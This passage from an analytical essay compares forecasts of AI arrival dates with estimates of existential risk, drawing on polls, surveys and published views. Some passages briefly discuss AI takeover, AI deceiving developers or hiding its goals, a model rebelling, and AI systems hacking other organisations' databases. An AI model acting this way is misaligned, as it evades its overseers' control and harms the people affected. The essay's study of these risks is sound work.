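McAleese had less evidence for the shape of the line. Progress could slow as researchers run out of easy problems. It could also speed up as the field grows, and as researchers become more confident about which techniques the first superintelligence will use, since experiments on the wrong kind of system may not help much. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. He adds that even uneven progress has a linear average rate, but knowing the average doesn't help anyone estimate the risk for a particular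 year. If nearly all the progress came in the last ten of the fifty years, superintelligence after 20 years would still carry a risk close to 50%. If the risk instead halved every ten years, it would be 12.5% by then, compared with 30% on the straight line.

McAleese also counts risks from sources other than AI, to find the arrival date that would minimise total existential risk. An aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from many other threats, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. Using Ord's estimates, he finds that asteroids, volcanoes, natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. He estimates that a year of alignment research reduces risk by about 300 times that amount.

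The risk from new technologies is a stronger reason to want superintelligence early. Engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, some of them unforeseen, carry a total risk of about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, this is 0.08 percentage points a year, so a ten-year delay would add less than one point of risk from these sources while removing ten points of risk from AI. McAleese is less confident than this calculation suggests, because such risks may jump when a dangerous technology appears. He would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies too.

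A commenter in another online discussion calculated how high the other risks would have to be for someone to want AGI early. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing an existential disaster if it arrives in 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrives in 2050, and that no later disaster is possible if AGI goes well. Humanity then has a 40% chance of surviving with the 2030 date. The 2050 date would give the same chance if humanity had a 20% risk of destroying itself in some other way between 2030 and 2050 (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). Ord's estimate of 8% per century for the other risks amounts to less than 2% over twenty years.

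Someone much more worried about engineered pandemics could reasonably want AGI soon, even if they believe that early AGI is more likely to be misaligned. Wanting AGI soon is therefore not a sign of optimism about alignment.

### Other people's risk curves

Lifland also invited readers to enter their own forecasts, and about 40 people on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong did so for some or all of the periods. Their median risk estimates were about 87% for AGI before 2025, 75% for 2025 to 2030, 65% for the 2030s, 46% for 2040 to 2060 and 34% after that. Of the 34 people who answered for both the first period and the last, 32 gave a lower risk for the last. The median fall was 49 percentage points, and 27 people's estimates fell by more than Lifland's, which fell by 20.

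The respondents were volunteers from two forums where many people worry about AI, so their high figures are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Lifland also hadn't defined AGI, so some of their answers may have differed because they had different systems in mind. When someone asked whether his own forecast implied that misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe, he replied that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would, especially if AGI was defined fairly weakly.

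The forecasting site Metaculus turned the exercise into a standing question in October 2022. In November 2025, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) showed a risk of 50% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, 28% in the 2030s, 16% from 2040 to 2059 and 15% in the rest of the century. These appear to be the combined forecasts of the site's users. The risk falls steeply at first and then barely changes, as if another decade would help a great deal but a further forty years would add little. But forecasters have a weak incentive to get these numbers right, because the question is due to be settled in 2125 and nobody would survive to reward a correct forecast of extinction.

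We can apply two invented timelines to several of these curves to see how much timelines matter for different people. The short timeline gives a 50% chance of AGI between 2025 and 2030, 30% in the 2030s, 10% between 2040 and 2060, and 10% later. The long timeline gives 10%, 10%, 30% and 50% for the same periods.

| Whose risk curve | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Total with the short timeline | Total with the long timeline |
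|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| Median of the poll | 74.5% | 65% | 46% | 34% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 56.0% | 49.0% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 44.6% | 32.4% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% | 36.5% | 20.1% |
| A poll respondent whose risk mostly rises | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 21.5% | 36.3% |
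| Quintin Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Switching from the long timeline to the short one adds 21 points to Kokotajlo's total, 7 to Lifland's and 1 to Pope's. Replacing Pope's curve with Kokotajlo's has a much larger effect, adding 72 points with the short timeline and 52 with the long one. Pope's risk falls by a third between the first and last columns, proportionally more than Lifland's, but his total changes very little because he thinks AGI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whenever it comes.

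### Forecasts for a single date

Many people have estimated the risk under only one timeline. The blog post *Why I’m Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* (2022) argued that AI wouldn't pose an existential risk for the next 10 to 20 years. It predicted that companies would concentrate on specialised tools based on large models, and that slow adoption by industry would hold back the spread of AI.

Two commenters compared their estimates of the risk if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived within ten years. One said 25% and the other 20%, and both said this was higher than their overall risk estimate. The second commenter agreed with much of the post, which the first took to mean that they believed early AI would be safer. The second replied that they "definitely" didn't believe that, and read the post as saying that dangerous AI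 was more than ten years away.

Another commenter on *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* put the existential risk from AI in the next decade at perhaps 50% or more. On the second commenter's view, AI arriving within ten years carries a 20% risk, so the risk for the decade couldn't exceed 20% even if AI were certain to arrive. At least 30 points of the difference must therefore come from disagreement about what would happen after AI arrives, rather than about when it arrives.

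Other people think the date makes almost no difference. One person put the overall risk at about 1 in 20, assuming that people concerned about the long-term future could halve it. They thought the figure would be "very slightly higher" if AGI came this century, because there would be less time to prepare.

Few people seem to have published a full risk curve in 2025 or 2026. Newer forecasts usually give a single total or consider only one arrival date. In *AI Risk timelines*, Greg Colbourn (2026) argued in January that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving that year and that nobody would solve alignment in time. He wanted governments to ban superintelligence by the date at which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived, instead of waiting for the median date. One reader replied that AGI had at most a 10% chance of arriving that year and at most a 10% chance of causing doom if it did, which implies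 a risk of at most 1% from AGI in 2026. Both positions allow a 10% chance of AGI that year, so the two disagreed mostly about how dangerous it would be.

Another forecaster recently put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. That estimate could come from a 70% chance of AGI in that period and a 50% risk of takeover if it arrives, or from a 40% chance of AGI and a risk of nearly 90%. Unless the forecaster also gives one of those figures, readers can't tell how the estimate would change if AGI seemed further away.

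One blogger gave enough detail to show how little timelines can matter. They put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 85% and their p(doom) at 2.76%. If they had been certain of AGI by 2040 and kept their other views the same, their p(doom) would have risen only to about 3.2%. About a year later they published a new estimate of 17.42%, partly because they had become less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness. AI systems had become more intelligent but still did things that the systems themselves admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases.

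### How much of the disagreement comes from timelines?

Differences in timelines could explain a moderate share of the spread in p(doom) among the poll's respondents, but their disagreement about the risk for any given arrival date was larger. For AGI arriving in the 2030s, their risk estimates ranged from 3% to 96%, with the middle half between 41% and 75%. Someone with the median risk estimate for each arrival date would have to switch from one fairly extreme timeline to the opposite one to change their overall p(doom) by 20 percentage points.

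The effect should be smaller in a group whose members expect AGI at about the same time. Between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, the median curve in the poll falls by about 1.3 points for each year of delay. Lifland's curve falls by about 0.7 points and the Metaculus curve by about 3. Even on the steepest curve, a five-year difference would change the risk by about 15 points, less than the standard deviation of 24 points among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026.

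How much a forecaster's risk estimate should change with the arrival date depends partly on which dangers extra time can reduce. In one exchange, an optimist argued that AI systems probably wouldn't try to deceive people, and that developers would probably notice if they did. The optimist also argued that warning shots would make companies afraid to release systems they didn't trust, and that any damage would probably be limited. A critic agreed that the date doesn't affect whether AI tries to deceive people, but found the account as a whole implausible if everything had to happen by 2035. A forecaster who thinks deception is the main uncertainty will therefore change their estimate less with the date than one who mostly worries about whether companies and governments will react in time.

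Forecasters don't all agree that a later arrival means lower risk. Two of the poll's respondents gave a higher risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI before 2025. The respondent in the table went from 25% before 2025 down to 15% for the 2030s, then up to 45% after 2060. The other rose from 28% to 63%. Neither explained why in the thread, but someone who expected late AGI to use a new and less manageable method would give estimates like these. Switching from the long timeline to the short one would lower the total risk for the respondent in the table by about 15 points.

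## Could group membership or general pessimism explain the link?

General pessimism, or how people come to join the AI safety field, could produce a correlation as weak as the −0.25 in the Summit survey even if nobody had reasoned from one belief to the other. People who give high estimates for one kind of catastrophe tend to give high estimates for others, but nobody has shown that this pessimism also shortens their timelines. Staff at some AI organisations are far more worried than staff at others, though the surveys are small and rarely ask about both beliefs.

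### A general factor of doom

Heninger got the idea of a "general factor of doom" from a survey of climate negotiators and scientists that Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger published in 2019. It asked for their views on geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. The sample was 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering* (2019). The experts who feared the worst damage, and had least faith in current efforts to prevent it, were less open to geoengineering than the others. Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that the two researchers had expected the opposite.

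Heninger guessed that each expert had one overall sense of how badly climate change would go, and answered every question from it. The damage will be severe, current efforts will fail, and geoengineering won't work either. He wondered whether people who work on AI alignment do something similar, and listed nine questions on which they might:

1. How soon will someone develop AGI?
2. How fast will takeoff be after that?
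3. Are good values fragile, so that a slightly wrong set would be much worse?
4. How hard is it to teach values to an AI?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down?
6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good rules for AI research?
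9. How hard is it to put those rules into effect and enforce them?

It seemed to him that many people's answers to these questions are correlated, though he admitted he had no good evidence. He accepted that some pairs of answers should be correlated. For example, someone who thinks AGI is simple to build might expect both an early date and a fast takeoff. But the nine questions make 36 pairs, and he would be surprised if careful reasoning connected them all.

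Heninger proposed testing this by asking people about several gloomy outcomes that have no obvious connection. A climate expert, for example, could estimate how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming, and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. Knowing about monsoons is little help in predicting American energy policy, so if the answers to many such questions were correlated, a general factor would be a good explanation. For AI, Heninger wanted a survey of safety researchers that covered more than two of the questions. His own spot check, which found no visible correlations, used machine-learning researchers. He also suggested checking whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others.

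He also suggests a test that needs no survey, which is to pick a gloomy or hopeful answer to each of the nine questions at random and then try to describe a plausible future in which all nine answers are true. If most of the 512 possible combinations make sense, logic can't explain why people's answers are correlated.

Heninger compares the general factor to two known biases, the halo effect and mood affiliation. In the halo effect, one good or bad impression of a person or brand spreads to everything else about them. Someone who becomes convinced that alignment is unsolved might likewise start to see every other fact about AI as worse, including when AGI will arrive. Mood affiliation means judging an argument by the mood it creates around an issue. A worried reader might reject a good argument for AGI in 2060 because it seems likely to make people relax. Heninger thinks the general factor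 is more specific than either bias and feels less emotional, because people back their forecasts with detailed arguments.

The climate survey is a poor example of general pessimism. The result reversed when Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger looked at the damage experts expected in their own countries. Experts who expected more damage at home were more open to geoengineering. If general pessimism determined all the answers, they should have been more opposed to it too.

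The survey also measured support for geoengineering, and people can oppose something without thinking it would fail. One of Heninger's commenters suspected that climate scientists who find geoengineering plausible are the most likely to oppose it, because it weakens the case for cutting emissions, but the commenter called their own remarks roughly 30% sophistry. Another commenter suggested, less cynically, that people who worry a lot about the climate usually have a solution they prefer, such as cutting emissions, and see geoengineering as a competitor to it. Similarly, people who hope that researchers will solve alignment might be pessimistic about regulation. A third person objected that no single climate policy would be enough, so geoengineering could add to the others instead of competing with them. None of them offered data about anyone's motives.

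### One picture of AGI behind many answers

Gloomy answers may be correlated because they follow from one view of how AI works, rather than because of bias. Kokotajlo replied to Heninger that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) should be strongly correlated, since the first two affect the third.

Richard Korzekwa partly agreed in another reply to Heninger. He described a common view that present research leads to AGI by default and with little warning. Someone who holds this view has reason to expect short timelines, a fast takeoff, a hard alignment problem, disaster if the first attempt fails, and great difficulty coordinating. Korzekwa gives the view substantial credence himself.

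But he didn't see why it should make people believe several other things that pessimists often believe as well. He gave four examples:

- Warning shots won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody will pour resources into AGI even if there is a serious effort to stop them.
- Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, hardly matters strategically.
- The cost of computing will keep falling at about the present rate.

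He thought a belief that anything is hard to align, including institutions and whole civilisations, might explain some of these, but he found the case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo basically agreed that the four should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff speed, and said people should measure the actual correlation to find out how much bias there is.

This sharpens Heninger's test. If people with short timelines also expect a fast takeoff, either general pessimism or a shared picture of AGI could explain the link. If they are also unusually sure that warning shots will change nothing, the shared picture explains less and general pessimism becomes more plausible. The question about computing costs would be a bad choice, because cheaper computing is itself a reason to expect AGI sooner.

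Another commenter, leogao, thought that most of the nine answers should be correlated because many of the questions test the same underlying model from different directions. He argued that some combinations of answers are incoherent, and that people who are good at finding the truth should end up agreeing on most questions. He himself gave the gloomy answer to six of the nine, but he didn't expect it to be hard to teach values to an AGI, thought that designing good rules would be relatively easy, and said simple alignment failures were already happening. One person's answers prove little, but a single level of pessimism wouldn't produce this mixture by itself.

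### Does pessimism extend to timelines?

The best evidence for general pessimism comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and the use of nuclear weapons. Those who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Heninger suggested a similar comparison of pessimism across fields.

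Other explanations are less psychological. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile has a good reason to worry about all three dangers. People also differ in how willing they are to give very small probabilities, so someone who rarely goes below 1% will look more worried about everything than someone who is comfortable with 0.01%. The tournament also pooled specialists with superforecasters, which could by itself produce a correlation if one group gave lower figures for every danger.

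A correlation between people's estimates of different risks also doesn't show that pessimism affects timelines. In the institute's later study, the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed greatly about the risk but gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100. If a general factor had determined all their answers, the sceptics should also have doubted that powerful AI would arrive. Even if the groups had different decades in mind, their agreement is hard to reconcile with a general factor that strongly affects timelines.

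A weaker general factor could still account for the Summit result. Suppose pessimism correlates at 0.5 with expecting AGI soon and at 0.5 with thinking it dangerous, and nothing else connects the two beliefs. The beliefs would then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about what the survey found, even though pessimism would explain only a quarter of the variation in each. A shared picture of AGI with the same correlations would produce the same result, so we can't tell from the size of the Summit correlation which explanation is right.

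Heninger's idea also assumes that an early date is the pessimistic answer. That is true for someone who fears AGI, but someone who hopes it will cure diseases and end poverty may find a late date more depressing. An optimist with that hope would give an early date and a low risk. General pessimism could therefore link short timelines to high risk among people who fear AGI and to low risk among enthusiasts. In a survey that included both groups, the two effects could cancel out.

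Moods probably have more influence on estimates that people haven't worked out in detail. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the risk at 10–20%, as saying that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Communities may also report different risks partly because they use the numbers differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

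### Two outlooks among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Severin Field, 2025) is a more recent survey that covers a wider range of beliefs, though not when participants expect AGI. It collected answers from 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

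He found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can simply turn them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

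Field also reports that the "tool" group preferred "shorter AGI timelines", but the question was when people *should* build AGI, with options ranging from never to as fast as possible. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and wish that nobody would ever build it. Field therefore found that people who think AI is controllable are keener to have it soon, not that they expect it sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

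Three of the other statements come closer to the question of timelines and risk:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups most inclined to treat AGI as a present concern were also the most worried about catastrophe. But the first statement is partly about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in 2070 and thinks alignment needs fifty years of work would disagree with it just as strongly as someone who expects AGI in 2028.

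The safety researchers had the most confidence in existing paradigms, which can be a reason for optimism about alignment, yet they were the least likely to think the risk is overstated. Any effect of this confidence on their views of the risk was too weak to make them the most optimistic group.

However, only seven safety researchers appear to have answered these questions, since all nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh. The industry averages similarly fit a group of 14. A few people from a different fellowship could have changed the safety researchers' averages considerably.

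Field thinks some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety. Only 21% of participants knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risk overstated (correlation −0.23). But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first.

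In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave participants one of four short passages, some of which argued that AI is dangerous, and then asked for their views again. Their opinions barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, although a few minutes of reading is very different from years of working among people who discuss them.

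### How joining the field can create a link

Selection can make two unrelated beliefs look connected when both affect who enters a group. Suppose short timelines and high risk estimates are unrelated among 100 people, with 25 people holding each of the four combinations. Everyone who has short timelines or thinks the risk is high joins the AI safety field, and the other 25 do something else.

The field then has 75 members. Of the 50 with short timelines, 25 think the risk is high. All 25 with long timelines think it is high, because they would not have joined otherwise. A survey of the field would find that people with short timelines are much more optimistic than people with long ones, although the two beliefs were unrelated in the original 100 people and nobody has changed their mind.

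The result depends on how the two beliefs combine to make people join:

| Who joins the field | High risk among members with short timelines | High risk among members with long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with at least one of the beliefs | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| 64% of people with both beliefs, 16% with one, 4% with neither | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 80% of people with both beliefs, 20% of everyone else | 20 of 25 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

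If either belief is enough to make someone join, members with short timelines look more optimistic than other members. If each belief multiplies a person's chance of joining by the same factor whether or not they hold the other, as in the middle row, no link appears. If people mostly join when they think AGI is both close and dangerous, members with short timelines look more pessimistic.

In the bottom row, the correlation between short timelines and high risk is 0.3, slightly stronger than the link among the Summit's attendees, so selection alone could have produced the whole Summit result. But if either belief had been enough to bring people into the field, selection would have weakened the link, and the correlation among people in general would be stronger than the −0.25 that the survey found.

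It isn't clear which row is more realistic. Someone who thinks AGI is close and dangerous has an urgent reason to work on safety, which favours the bottom row. Someone who thinks it is dangerous but decades away may still work on safety, since research takes a long time. Someone who thinks it is close and safe may prefer to help build it, and would then appear in surveys of AI companies but not in surveys of safety leaders. If people joined the safety field only because they thought the risk was high, whatever their timelines, selection wouldn't link unrelated beliefs, though it would reduce the variation in risk estimates.

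Surveys of people already in AI safety can't settle whether group membership explains the link, because they leave out everyone who considered the field and went elsewhere. It would help to ask people about their timelines and their optimism about alignment when they apply for a first job or fellowship in AI safety, and then compare those who enter the field with those who don't.

### Employers and communities

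If employers attract people with particular views or shape the views of their staff, a person's workplace should predict their survey answers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and other organisations that worked on long-term risks from AI. He published the 44 replies he received in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the chance of the same outcome because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median estimates were 20% and 30%, respectively.

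Bensinger plotted the answers by employer but did no analysis. He noted that at least four people at the Future of Humanity Institute gave about 10% for both questions, well below the overall medians, as one would expect if colleagues tend to think alike. But answers varied widely across the community. One respondent put both chances at about 2% and another put both above 95%. The first thought humanity had about a 94% chance of achieving AGI, so doubt that AGI would arrive can't explain those low estimates.

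Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would answer a question similar to his first one with a probability above 10%. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five did so (58%). He thought the gap was partly due to changes in the field since 2017.

The figures may be too high or too low for the whole community, since most people he surveyed didn't reply and respondents may have known that Bensinger thinks the risk is high. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the estimates were higher than several others published at the time, though the questions differed. Bensinger also didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so we can't tell from his data whether people's workplaces predict both beliefs.

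In April 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture surveyed its staff about AI timelines and risk, and 23 responded (Conjecture, 2023). Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from a failure to control AI was 70%, and nobody gave less than 10%. Most expected AGI around either 2030 or 2035. Conjecture's staff thus combined short timelines with pessimism, but only their pessimism was unusual. Their dates were close to the Metaculus forecast of 2031, which they had probably seen while answering, and to the dates given at the 2026 Summit, where the median risk estimate was only 25% even though the question was broader.

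The company didn't report whether the employees with earlier dates were more worried than their colleagues. The results also don't show why the staff agreed so much. They may have joined because they already shared the founders' views, or picked up those views at work.

Newer evidence about employers is mostly anecdotal. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could do this (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, a theory behind the company's work is that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely if it gets there first. Someone can therefore help build AGI while thinking it may well end in disaster.

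Critics can suggest a self-serving motive for any group's beliefs. Employees of AI companies might want to believe that AGI is close and that their employer can handle it. Safety researchers might overrate the danger that justifies their work, and academics might underrate methods that only large companies can afford to develop. The surveys weren't designed to test these hypotheses.

Resignations can also change how common a belief is at a company. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers think the risk is high and 10 of those 30 leave, the share who think so falls from 30% to 22%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Surveys that followed the same people into and out of their jobs could show whether employers change people's beliefs or just gather people who already agree.

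## Which prominent figures hold each combination of the two beliefs, and have both views moved together?

Well-known people hold all four combinations of the two beliefs, and those who change their views on one don't always change them on the other. Geoffrey Hinton came to expect AGI sooner and to fear it more at about the same time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2026 for slower AI development because progress had sped up, but he still thinks developers can make the risks very small.

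| Expects AGI | Fairly optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Probably within ten years | Dario Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Buck Shlegeris |
| Probably later, or expects slow effects | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Yann LeCun | Steven Byrnes |

Most of these people are known partly for their strong views, so their examples show which combinations an informed person can hold, but not how common each one is. Someone who expects AGI around 2045 and is moderately worried about it is unlikely to become famous for those views.

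### Optimists who expect AGI soon

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off. He uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at once. He saw a decent chance of it within two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as a "strong belief" that it would come within a year or two, and left out the later dates he allowed for.

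Dario Amodei expects powerful AI soon because AI has improved steadily for a decade as developers added computing power, and because AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next model. His reasons for optimism about alignment are separate. He thinks pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof when they predict that AI will seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. They assume that a model pursues only one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. Later training is thought mostly to select among these personalities.

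Amodei still thinks misalignment is likely enough to worry about. He suggests that a model might rebel because it has read many stories about AI rebelling, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, and that testing might not reveal such a problem. He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, but he is also talking about terrorism, dictatorship and economic upheaval, so this isn't simply an estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds. His beliefs about timelines and alignment both come partly from watching Anthropic build its models, but he doesn't base either one on the other.

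Leopold Aschenbrenner was optimistic for different reasons. In 2023 he thought hardly anyone was doing serious work on aligning superhuman AI, and that short timelines would mean a lot of trouble if this didn't change. He was optimistic anyway because he considered alignment a machine-learning problem that researchers could increasingly study by experiment. He saw the lack of progress as almost no evidence of how hard the problem was, because so little effort had gone into it. He also expected society to start taking the risk seriously very suddenly, as the United States did with covid in early 2020, when it went from dismissing the virus to locking down within a couple of weeks. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and he still considered alignment solvable.

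Two readers of the 2023 essay disagreed about alignment for reasons that don't depend on when AGI arrives. One wanted people to be more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic about stopping AI. This reader argued that no AI could be aligned with all people, companies and countries because they don't share one set of values, but that eight billion people ought to be able to restrain about 100,000 AI researchers. The other reader answered that an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would be good enough.

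Barak, a computer science professor at Harvard who works on OpenAI's alignment team, is also hopeful but harder to classify. In a note added to his essay *You will be OK* in January 2026, he predicted that AI would most likely improve the lives of the vast majority of people about as much as all progress since pre-industrial times has, though he did not guarantee it. When a commenter asked him to imagine that AGI was at least twenty years away, he replied that progress would then have fallen well short of what many people in AI expect, and that AI's effects over those twenty years, good and bad, might not be extremely significant.

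### Pessimists who expect AGI soon

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and Lifland works there too. In 2025 the group expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Kokotajlo thinks that early arrival and a fast takeoff each make catastrophe more likely, so his short timelines are one of his reasons for pessimism.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing down for "even an extra year or two", and using the time to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and examine their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling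 dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he describes, which would therefore probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible.

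Both men take seriously the possibility of superintelligence within a few years. They disagree mostly about how much work alignment still needs, so Lifland could become much more optimistic without changing his timeline.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with the pessimists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to build superintelligence while setting a good example for its rivals. This possible motive is a reason to examine Amodei's evidence closely, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong.

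Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling misaligned AI at Redwood Research, is less pessimistic than Kokotajlo. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, so he presumably puts the chance of AGI by then well above that. He also said that his view of how long it would take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence was similar to the AI Futures Project's.

Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of literal human extinction after an AI takeover at around 25%. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% estimate for a takeover in the next decade gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. He could therefore truthfully report a p(doom) of either 35% or 9%, and someone who heard only the 9% figure might take him for an optimist.

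### Pessimism that doesn't depend on a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the research institute MIRI, are confident about what superintelligence would do but don't commit to a particular date for it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't argue for a specific timeline.

MIRI's researchers write in *The Problem* that they are uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They are much surer that the outcome would be bad, and MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

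People at MIRI with different timelines share a worry about catastrophe from AI. One wrote in response to *AI 2027* that humanity would most likely lose control of Earth in 2028. Another, who works on the risk of extinction, described their timelines as "somewhat bearish", meaning that they expect AGI later than many of their peers do.

MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present knowledge and methods. It argues that many of the relevant problems don't appear in systems weak enough to be safe, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt. It accepts that developers could in principle build AI without these problems, but calls this a long-term hope. Building superintelligence later would help only if researchers learned a great deal in the meantime, which is why MIRI wants governments to halt development.

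Shlegeris objected that *The Problem* leaves out the possibility of several years in which developers can learn from AI that is about as capable as people. One critic in the same discussion thought three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely.

A defender of MIRI's view compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However slowly it grows, its owners have only ever handled a dragon too small to burn the city down, and they can't be certain that the same methods will work once it is big enough. The reply was that nobody can avoid all risk, but the argument doesn't show that failure is likely, because things often keep working in new conditions, as a machine built in America usually does in Australia.

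The same reply distinguished the point at which AI becomes able to overpower people from the point at which it starts wanting to, which pessimists tend to treat as one. The two may come at quite different levels of ability. If the desire comes much later, developers will have AI that is better than they are at most things and willing to help. If it comes much earlier, they can observe the problem and test solutions while the AI is still weak. This doesn't guarantee success, since an AI could learn to hide what it wants, but it is a good reason to ask pessimists how long the period between the two points might last, which may matter more than the year it begins.

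### The "normal technology" debate

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of short timelines. They call AI a "normal technology" and expect people to adopt it slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

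The AI Futures Project replied that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt anything. It also argued that AI could transform the world without first spreading through the whole economy, because the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

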